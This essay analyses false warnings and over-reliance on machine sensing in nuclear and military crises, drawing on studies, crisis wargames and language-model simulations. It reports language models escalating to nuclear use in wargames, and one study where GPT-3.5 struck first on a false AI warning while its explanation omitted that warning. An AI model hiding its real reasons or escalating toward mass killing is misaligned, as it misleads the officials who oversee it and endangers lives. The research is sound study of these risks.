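*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before a person had checked. Then radar interference created a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no real target at the false track, its missile homed in on the F-18.

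Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, thought the officer did not deserve the reprimand an Army board recommended. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The second look failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. Anyone adding such a step should therefore test whether crews can predict its effect.

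### Training with planted errors

Tao's results are the most direct evidence for letting people see a machine fail before they rely on it. Seeing one obvious mistake in training brought the rate of first strikes back almost to that of the group with no AI. But the final crisis contained only a false warning, so the experiment does not show whether the same people would have ignored a true one. That is a real danger, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

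Trainers should therefore plant false alerts and missed threats among many correct results, then score people on how well they distinguish the errors from the correct results. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real ones, which can be plausible, as the Patriot's false missile track was. People trained on absurd alerts learn to catch only absurd alerts. Trainers also have to keep exercise data off live displays, as NORAD learned when a simulated attack appeared on its screens in 1979.

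After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shoot-downs to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's labels. Hawley considers this an improvement but notes that the Army did not make the training much longer. Senior leaders are harder to train. *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that, according to some former officials, high-level officials sometimes thought they needed no more training.

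### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer who writes down a judgment before seeing the classifier's label cannot copy that judgment from the label. Everyone in the aircraft experiments wrote down a judgment first, so those experiments cannot show whether doing so helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These methods reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did, although people liked them less.

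Having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's can also make them more averse to its advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A warning center could counter this by automatically sending every disagreement to another person.

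That second reader should not know the first result. In a 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had earlier judged to be a match, but said the pair came from a notorious false match. Four of the five no longer called it a match. On the *Vincennes*, a person who had never heard "F-14" and looked only at the altitude would probably have reported a climbing plane.

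No published study has tested either method in a warning center. Both take time, and a Patriot crew facing a missile has seconds. They are much better suited to reviewing a satellite image of a depot, where an extra five minutes rarely matters.

### Showing uncertainty and reasons

A confidence score does not help if it stays high when the machine is wrong, as it did for Petrov's system and for the satellite-image classifiers in heavy cloud. Even a score that reliably drops when the machine is likely to be wrong may not improve decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, participants predicted people's incomes with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them trust it at the right times, but it did not make the joint predictions more accurate, probably because the participants had little information that the AI lacked.

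In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the answer independently. For the depot image, a link to last week's photograph of the same spot would encourage this checking more than a paragraph on why the object resembles a launcher.

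An explanation can also leave out the real reason. Tao gave the nuclear scenario to GPT-3.5, a now-obsolete language model. It struck first in 9 of 10 runs with the false AI warning and in no runs without it. In 5 of those 9 runs, its explanation omitted the warning and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. An officer reading that explanation would have thought a second system had found the threat independently.

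### Finding over-reliance in the logs

Once a center knows which of the classifier's readings were right, it can calculate how often each officer agreed with the right ones and with the wrong ones. The three officers below are invented and work with a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time.

| Officer | Agrees when it is right | Agrees when it is wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
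| A | 98% | 90% | 97.9% |
| B | 97% | 40% | 96.4% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 69.6% |

A and B have similar values in the last column, but A approves nearly everything, while B catches most of the errors. C catches slightly more errors than B but rejects far too many correct readings. Even B is not clearly better than the classifier alone, because in 1,000 readings it catches 6 of the classifier's 10 errors but also rejects about 30 correct readings. B is worth using if a rejection sends the image to someone else, but not if it cancels a true warning.

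Ten errors are also too few to judge an officer by. If an officer agrees with 4 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the officer's true rate of agreement runs from 12 to 74 percent. Planting errors can provide more cases, although officers may behave differently if they can tell which ones are planted.

Agreement with a wrong label does not prove over-reliance, because an officer and a classifier can each misread a blurred image independently. The center should show the same images to people who cannot see the label. If 30 percent of them make the same mistake, and 40 percent of those who see the label do, the label accounts for only 10 of those 40 percentage points. If officers record a first judgment before seeing the label, the center can measure its effect directly by counting how often they abandon a right answer for a wrong label and how often they keep a wrong answer despite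 a right label.

These counts miss threats that the classifier didn't flag, and alarms that an officer dismissed and nobody followed up. To find both, someone has to take a random sample of dismissed alarms and hours without alarms each month and examine the original sensor data.

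## What crisis games have found about misperception

In a crisis game, people play a country's leaders or officials in an invented emergency. Real attack warnings seldom reach a head of government, so games are one of the few ways to observe how people respond to them. Some games are experiments, in which the organizers change one fact for half of the players and compare what the two groups do. Most are closer to seminars, and their organizers report what the players chose and said. Players in a seminar may notice a danger nobody had thought of, but the game can't be used to measure how common it is.

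Two of the games below, one about an attack of unknown origin and one about a missile alarm, did not involve machine learning. In most of the others, players read about AI systems in their briefing papers or discussed imaginary ones.

### Looking for more evidence

Hermann, Hermann and Cantor (1974), in *Counterattack or Delay*, analyzed a series of simulations in which a nation's decision-makers were warned of an imminent strategic attack from an unidentified source and could counterattack or delay. Seven factors seemed to influence the choice. Three concerned the nation's resources, namely its economy, its armed forces and whether it had a system that helped its weapons survive an attack. Two were the decision-makers' impressions of how tense the world was and how ambiguous the situation was. The other two were their style of deciding and their self-esteem.

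Some of these factors fit the earlier rule for acting on a warning. A system that protects weapons reduces the loss from waiting, and high tension may make an attack more likely. But the rule does not include self-esteem. If Hermann and colleagues are right, two governments with the same sensors and weapons could respond differently to the same warning because different people were in charge.

The evidence for any one factor is weaker than a planned experiment would give, because it comes from searching past runs that covered a wide range of variables. Such a search usually finds some patterns that are due to chance. If 40 variables were each tested at the usual 5 percent level, for example, about two would look important even if none were.

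Players in recent cyberattack exercises were slow to retaliate in the scenarios involving China and Russia because they did not know who had attacked, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). One participant wanted to impose costs without escalating but was unsure "who to impose costs against." Another said the team had to "hurry up and wait," because it needed time to identify the attacker but also felt it had to do something forceful.

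Looking for more evidence can itself alarm an opponent. Hersman and colleagues studied this in 2019 through eight exercises with nearly 150 people, part of CSIS's On the Radar project. Five exercises were set in a crisis over Taiwan, in which American ships had lost reliable satellite navigation and several American satellites had stopped sending images. The other three were set in a more advanced crisis in Korea, where North Korean troops had already crossed into the South.

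In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways to collect more information. A policy team, playing senior American officials, then voted on each proposal. The table shows some of the results.

| Proposal | Approved, China | Approved, North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AI program for analyzing data | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Drone flights | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Cyber espionage | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
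| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

The policy teams wanted more information, but they usually attached conditions to how it was collected. For example, they kept drones out of the opponent's airspace and wanted a diplomatic message to accompany the launch of small satellites.

The players saw several ways in which better sensing could lead to escalation. If the opponent publicly shot down a surveillance aircraft, Washington might feel forced to respond. An opponent that discovered a hidden sensor might misunderstand its purpose or be unable to tell an unarmed underwater drone from an armed one. The players worried particularly about spying on command networks because they could not find a good way to separate nuclear networks from conventional ones. The technology teams consistently underestimated the players' caution and thought some of their decisions were irrational.

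Recent news also affected the players. In a session held after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, the group wanted to send crewed aircraft into the disputed area before any drones, because it thought China would find a drone too easy or appealing a target. Hersman and colleagues suggest this was recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest event.

The votes record what these groups chose, and Hersman and colleagues did not design the exercises to produce repeatable figures. The two scenarios differed in both the opponent and the stage of the crisis, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The researchers also report the results for crewed aircraft inconsistently, listing one approval against North Korea in their table but stating in the text that there were none.

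### Minutes to decide

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, created the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that puts one person at a time in the role of an American president during a missile alarm. Most players acted when they had only minutes to decide.

*'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021) describes one journalist's turn in a crisis game. In the game, early-warning sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. Officials had high confidence that the missiles were heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos, and expected about 2 million American deaths. A general pointed to a clock showing 12 minutes and 44 seconds and said the country would lose all its land-based missiles if the president did not decide before it reached zero. A siren was sounding, and the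 national security adviser was stuck in traffic.

A military aide then laid out three retaliatory strikes. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians and the largest 30 to 45 million. Borger rejected all three and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed, which proved the attack was real. This resembles the Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

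Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that most participants had chosen an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond." Riles's notes from a podcast interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, put the share who launched at two-thirds, which leaves more than "very few" who did not. The two accounts may describe different groups of participants, or reflect different ways of counting people like Borger, who ordered a delayed strike.

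The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with Weiner and Kütt on the project. The researchers collected the data between September and December 2021, in one experiment and two controlled observations. They think the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would decide rationally during an incoming attack.

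The decision to launch does not by itself show irrationality, because someone who believed the warning and put great value on keeping the silo missiles might choose it after careful thought. Weiner's account of how people decided is better evidence. Participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and Weiner thought some picked an option just to get it over with. This is one researcher's impression, but others should be able to check it against the transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterward, which Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited for release in December 2025.

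Time pressure probably contributed to the high launch rate, but the published results do not compare short deadlines with long ones. The general's warning may also have contributed. It implied that the United States would lose every silo missile if it waited, but the simulations that Falcone and colleagues cite suggest that hundreds would survive.

The list of options may also have encouraged people to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner told some people explicitly that they could choose not to launch. They made that choice more often than people who saw only a list of strikes. The increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests that some of them had wanted to hold back but had not thought of it as an option.

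In another survey described in the same article, the psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and their colleagues found that people were more willing to use a nuclear weapon if they also saw an option that would kill more people. Some who would have refused a single nuclear option accepted a strike that killed 100,000 civilians when the alternative killed 2 million. The aide's three options in the simulation similarly included two strikes larger than the first. Neither survey put people through a missile alarm, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown.

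### Asking how the machine knows

When the journalist Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, aides replied that nobody could be sure, and the national security adviser recalled a recent report of an attempted attack on the warning network. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kütt works, confirms that the scenario leaves open the possibility of a cyberattack or technical error. According to Riles, many participants launched even after hearing that the alarm might be false.

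This does not show that people ignore doubts about a sensor. Officers in 1979 and 1980 rejected false warnings because they could check direct readings from satellites and radars. A player who cannot get answers about a warning can only launch or wait. To find out whether leaders would check a warning, organizers would have to give players a way to check it, such as a second sensor's reading that takes three minutes to arrive.

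Players who had more time and an unfamiliar machine asked many questions. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which experts on technology and the region worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organizers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room.

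Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI might slow decisions down, although its supporters usually expect it to speed them up. They also see a risk that officials will defer to it. One expert compared having an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since people might hesitate to contradict either. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how many experts questioned the AI or would have followed it, so both conclusions are their impressions as organizers.

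Officials might question a new warning system closely, then stop after it has been right a few times. The assistant in the workshop was new and had no track record. In Tao's experiment, people whose AI had been right in four earlier crises were much more likely to follow its false warning in the fifth.

The policy teams in the On the Radar exercises took a more useful approach. They generally distrusted unfamiliar technology and assumed a higher risk of failure than the technology teams did. They still approved the AI analysis program in 8 of 9 votes, a higher rate than for drones, perhaps because analyzing data already collected does not require entering anyone's territory. They required that the program be tested before the crisis and that its operators already have high confidence in it. One group wanted to share the program's results with allies but not its methods, which would have left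 the allies unable to judge the results for themselves.

Checking a source may also take too long to help. Chivvis and Kavanagh's scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. They point out that Congress and the public might demand a tough response before anyone had shown that the video was fake, and might keep demanding it afterward. Officials could then face pressure to act on a report they no longer believed.

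Few of these games varied the quality of machine sensing and measured the effect. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) came closer than most in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop wargame so that some vehicles had AI to interpret their surroundings. But the game simulated battles between companies, units of perhaps a hundred or more soldiers. It could test whether better sensing helps win a fight already under way, but not whether a leader should believe that one has begun.

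### Reading a rival's machines

In a wargame that RAND, an American research organization, ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, players also had to interpret the behavior of an opponent that used AI. China faced the United States and Japan in a future where all three had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, published a move-by-move account of the game.

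China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI system that helped China's commanders make decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises with their ships' missile defenses set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

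Next, on its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in the move. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a large missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after suffering damage and casualties. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

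Each side may have misjudged how the other saw the loss of a machine. China could have regarded attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk because they killed nobody, but these attacks led its opponents to sink a crewed submarine. RAND also reports that players tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. China did not react to the automatic missile defenses, however, so that case is no evidence that the message had any effect.

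RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives more support to another explanation, attributing the escalation partly to AI behavior that the other side could not understand and partly to the low psychological barrier to attacking something without a crew. In the moves it describes, no machine clearly acts before a person has time to stop it. Speed may have mattered within a move, but slower machines would not have made the strange blockade any clearer to the Americans.

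RAND also argued that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as was mainly true of Japan and the United States in the game. China mostly had the reverse, with AI making many decisions and people exposed to attack. RAND's argument is plausible, but a single game cannot establish it. China also started with more aggressive aims, which might have led to a war without any AI.

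CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested one part of the problem more carefully. In two exercises in early 2023, 29 people with at least 10 years of national security experience played officials of an invented country called Green. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple, was in a dispute with one of Green's allies. The organizers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave them the same information except about Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had integrated AI into its national security system, while the other knew only that Purple had AI.

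Purple's moves were fixed in advance, so both groups faced the same crisis. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which included diplomatic, economic and military measures. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green itself, including early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

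| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest responses, round 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Middle-level responses, round 1 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Typical military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack |

The difference in the third round was statistically significant. CSIS found no significant difference in how forceful the first-round responses were overall, which parts of Purple's military network players chose to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players who did not know about Purple's AI argued for escalating to end the fighting. Players who knew about it wanted to leave Purple's leaders and their algorithms a way out.

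The experiment tested the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI, and in the final round this seems to have made players more aggressive. CSIS interprets the results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the experiment cannot show this because Purple had AI in both groups. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival with no AI.

The sample was also small. If the players were split evenly, a standard test would have been likely to detect only a very large difference, such that about 85 percent of one group responded more forcefully than the other group's average player. It could easily have missed a smaller but still dangerous effect. But CSIS also reports six main comparisons, and even if AI knowledge made no difference, the chance that at least one would look significant would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95^6, if the tests were independent). The third-round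 result is worth testing again before anyone relies on it. Larger groups are possible. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a US-China crisis game with 214 national security experts, which its designers used mainly to compare people with language models.

The players' discussions help explain their choices. Players in both groups wanted more surveillance in the first round, as the On the Radar teams had, but worried about how the other side would interpret it. Some thought Purple's automated warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. The players decided the information was worth the risk and tried to reduce that risk through diplomacy. They generally saw the crisis as a contest between human leaders who used AI and directed most of their messages to those leaders.

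CSIS also argues that a warning algorithm trained on past events should seldom predict a war, because surveillance flights are common and wars are rare. That is true only if wars are also rare in the training data, and developers may instead include a larger share of wars to balance the data. Players who do not know how a rival trained its system cannot assume that it will seldom predict war.

Some players also noticed a danger in attacking Purple's communications. Without new data, Purple's AI might give its leaders worse or outdated advice just as they were deciding how to respond. Others wanted to slow the crisis by feeding false information to the programs advising Purple's leaders. This could instead convince those leaders that an attack was coming, but the game could not test that because Purple's moves were already fixed.

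The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop found a rival's AI much harder to interpret. Their scenario included intelligence that China had embedded an AI deep in its decision-making and removed the human from the process, so they could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen a given Chinese move. The CSIS players could more easily assume that people were still in charge, because nobody had told them otherwise. The difference between the two games may therefore come from their briefing papers rather than from disagreement among the experts.

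Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that American officials who knew China was using AI would tend to assume that the system's designers had intended an aggressive move, even if it was a malfunction. They cite Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's survey on retaliation for AI accidents, in which the experts knew that the deaths were accidental. Officials in the workshop's scenario would not know whether the move was accidental, so they might be even less forgiving.

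Participants in another exercise looked for ways to prevent such incidents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about drones and uncrewed ships operating near Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these systems even if China refused to adopt them or broke them after agreeing. Predictable behavior by one side could still prevent some collisions. In a 2024 report on such measures, CNAS argues that a few early adopters could also encourage other countries to follow.

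## Which game findings carry over to machine sensing

In most of these games, players learned of a threat from a briefing paper or from someone acting as an aide, not from a classifier. A finding carries over to machine sensing only if whatever made the players behave as they did would also affect people warned by a classifier.

The finding about time pressure carries over to machine sensing. Players in the missile-alarm simulation hurried because missiles were supposedly minutes away, and real missiles arrive just as fast whether an officer or a program detects them. A classifier might add a minute or two by raising the alarm sooner, but an official with 14 minutes instead of 12 would still have to decide quickly.

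The effect of expectations also carries over to machine sensing. One group in the On the Radar exercises changed its plans because Iran had just shot down an American drone, and worry about recent events would similarly affect how officials respond to a classifier's alarm. The effect of the list of options carries over as well. Participants in Weiner's survey held back more often when someone told them they could, and this effect doesn't depend on how the missiles were detected.

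Players in the cyberattack exercises were slow to retaliate because they did not know who had attacked. This finding only partly carries over to missile detection. A satellite that detects a missile also shows where it took off, so uncertainty about the attacker mostly disappears when the missile is launched from the attacker's own territory but remains when it is fired from a submarine.

Doubts about a human messenger in a game may not carry over to a classifier at all. A president can ask aides how they know something, notice their hesitation and remember their recent mistakes, but a classifier only provides a number. People might trust it less because they cannot question it, or more because it has no career interests, and researchers cannot tell which from a game with a human messenger. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts questioned an imaginary AI, but it recommended military actions, which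 they could judge for themselves, whereas few people in a cabinet room can judge an infrared plume.

A larger game suggests a danger largely unrelated to false alarms. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players were divided into 115 teams, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Some teams had secret access to the rival's nuclear command network, some learned that their own network was vulnerable, some had both conditions and some had neither. Teams with secret access took the biggest risks, including attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Fear about their own network did not push teams to strike first, but it encouraged some to give launch authority to lower commanders or automated systems.

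In the games, players took risks because they were confident in a capability. A classifier that seemed able to find all of a rival's mobile missiles could produce the same confidence, so this finding probably carries over to the search for targets. It carries over less well to attack warning, because a warning gives its recipient no secret advantage to exploit.

### Warnings without an error rate

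Most games provide little evidence about reliability itself, because players never learn how often the warning system is wrong. In the missile-alarm simulation, officials had "high confidence" in the warning. One player may have taken this to mean one false alarm a year and another to mean none ever. If both launched, nobody could tell whether either had trusted the warning too much, because the game didn't define how much trust was correct.

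*Human vs. Machine* came closest to filling this gap. Its final version covers 214 experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The carrier group had a new AI defense system that told friend from foe and chose targets. In half the briefings, the organizers reported that tests had found the system correct in 70 to 85 percent of its threat assessments. In the other half, they gave a range of 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained on the system.

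Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. In the second part of the game, the system fired on the boats and killed Chinese crew members. The teams' choices did change depending on whether they then learned that China was using the incident to escalate or trying to calm things down.

The stated accuracy should probably have affected the players' choices. The scenario included hundreds of incidents in three days, and a system judging 300 boats and aircraft would get 3 to 15 wrong at the higher accuracy and 45 to 90 wrong at the lower. But players may not have worked this out, and a single accuracy figure does not separate false alarms from misses. With about 24 teams on each side, the game had only a 29 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent in how often teams made a given choice, so the lack of a result is weak evidence that people ignore reliability.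 The teams were also setting rules for a weapon, not deciding whether a particular warning was true.

### How far to trust a crisis game

Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for experimental wargames simple enough to run dozens or hundreds of times, for example with and without AI advice. Games suit the subject because the systems are secret and the problems have no agreed answer. Rautenbach also argues that players who face the consequences of their choices over several turns behave more realistically than survey respondents. Schneider and colleagues add that a game can last for hours and lets a group argue, as a real cabinet would.

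A single dramatic game can also change people's minds even if it doesn't measure anything. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped weaken the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

The most serious objection to using games to study warnings is that players expect something to happen. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that games give players a strong bias toward action that real life does not. Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance of an attack during the week in the game, because there would be little reason to hold the game otherwise. With the invented warning system and its 10 false alarms a year, one alarm then has about a 72 percent chance of being true, compared with 5 percent in the invented crisis week. A player who launches at 72 percent may be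 reasoning well about the game, but the launch is little evidence of what the same person would do in office.

Players also know that nobody will die, which could make them more or less likely to escalate. Some may launch out of curiosity, while others may stay calmer than a frightened leader would. Many participants are students or junior officials. Even in the simple aircraft-identification task, West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as comparable civilians, so who plays matters, and presidents differ from both groups.

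Games with scripted intelligence may also make people look more willing to act on a doubtful warning than they are. Organizers write the evidence in advance, so a player who asks for something they did not foresee gets a vague reply and cannot check the warning the way officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

These faults affect some results more than others. If a game makes everyone twice as likely to launch, the launch rate is worthless as a forecast, but a difference between two randomly chosen groups of players may still be real. This is the best argument for Rautenbach's kind of game. The argument fails when the game pushes nearly everyone to the same choice, because the groups' results are then nearly identical.

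### Games played by language models

A language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours, which seems to solve the shortage of runs. Interest grew after Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had several models play invented nations for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Most of the models escalated, usually unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

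The newer studies differ widely on how often this happens. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between three models, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

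Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026). They gave eight models 151 written scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8 to 22 percent of answers, but each chose to use them in under 2 percent.

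GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In Payne's study, it used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. Some of the gap between the studies arises because each game offers many chances to use them. Payne's games averaged 16 choices. If each choice independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 28 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences in design.

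League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the goal given to the models led to nuclear use. In their games, models playing two nuclear-armed rivals found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side also had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not know which difference between the games mattered.

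*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game at George Mason University in which 15 NATO defense attachés and other senior officers played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia in an Arctic crisis. The instructions included a penalty for escalation, and ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin. This was a single game, but the instructions again seem to explain much of ChatGPT's behavior.

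Small changes in wording can matter as much as the goal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenseless rival. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 percent.

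All these studies test a machine as the decision-maker. A classifier that labels hot spots has no rival to beat and no attacks to choose from, so the suspected causes of escalation in these games do not apply to it. A model's launch rate also does not measure how often a classifier mistakes a cloud for a missile. Touchent's task contains no warning to judge, and Jensen and colleagues left out any option to ask for more information, so a model in their study could not have checked a doubtful warning even if it had received one.

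Payne's games come closest to misperception. The program sometimes replaced a chosen nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident. At least one such accident happened in 86 percent of games, and both times that GPT-5.2 ended up in an all-out nuclear war, an accident had turned a lesser strike or threat into one. The opponent had accurate information about what had happened but didn't know the intent, so these accidents resemble a correctly detected launch that nobody ordered.

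The studies are more relevant where a language model summarizes a sensor's warning for an official or suggests a response. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who saw only one answer would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Tao's test, in which a false AI alarm usually led GPT-3.5 to strike first, is even closer to this use. Those models are old, but an office could repeat either test on its current model in a day.

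A separate dispute is whether such games also reveal anything about people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call treating them as wargames a category error, because they produce data about models, not human judgment. League and Dawson accept that the data are about models but consider models worth studying because they may soon advise leaders.

*Human vs. Machine* mostly supports Panda and Reddie's doubts about using models to stand in for people. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on only 9. Describing all the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. A thousand runs of such a model would measure its tendencies precisely but would not show how much real teams vary.

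### The missing experiment

None of these games varied how often a machine's warnings were false and then measured whether a team of leaders acted on a warning. Tao let some participants see the AI make a mistake, but gave everyone the same time limit and did not provide a second sensor.

A better experiment would have teams of five play a cabinet in the same invented crisis. Each team would receive an intelligence briefing that puts the chance of an attack this week at 1 in 100, and then a missile warning. The organizers would randomly assign each team one version of each row below.

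| What varies | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms so far | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| Score on the screen | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Second sensor | None | Radar reading, 3 minutes after a request |
| Time to decide | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Source of the warning | Classifier | Officer with the same record |

The classifier detects 99 percent of attacks in both versions of the top row, but an alarm has about a 5 percent chance of being true in version A and 34 percent in version B. Teams that pay attention to the record should therefore be less willing to escalate in version A. The score should make no difference, because every team learns that alarms with high and low scores have proved true equally often. Any difference in how teams respond to 0.70 and 0.97 therefore measures the effect of the number itself. The last row directly tests whether people doubt a machine as they would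 doubt a person.

Each team should write down its estimate of the chance of attack before and after the alarm. If a team's first estimate is 50 percent despite the briefing, the organizers will know that it expected an attack because it was playing a game. Some sessions also need a real attack that the radar can detect, because otherwise a team that ignored every alarm would seem to have the best judgment.

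The organizers have to decide in advance what counts as escalation. The index of aggressiveness in *Human vs. Machine* counted gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, as well as leaving both targeting and firing to people. Counting intelligence gathering as aggressive would make the results of a study of warnings misleading, because asking for another reading is often the best move. Such a study could define escalation as raising the nuclear alert, sending bombers up or ordering a strike, and count requests for information separately.

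### How many teams it needs

Suppose 50 percent of teams escalate in one version and 30 percent in the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of teams needed on each side is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93

Here 0.4 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection. Published games have far fewer runs than required. The figures below assume that organizers split the runs evenly, except for Payne's, where the split is known.

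| Game | Runs | On each side of a comparison | Chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 115 teams | 29, or about 57 with conditions pooled | 34%, or 59% |
| *Human vs. Machine* | 48 teams | 24 | 29% |
| CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* | 29 people | 14 or 15 | 19% |
| Payne | 21 games between models | 9 and 12 | 15% |

Results have to be counted by team, because five people who make one decision together provide one result. Payne's figure also overstates the number of independent results, because the same three models played all 21 games.

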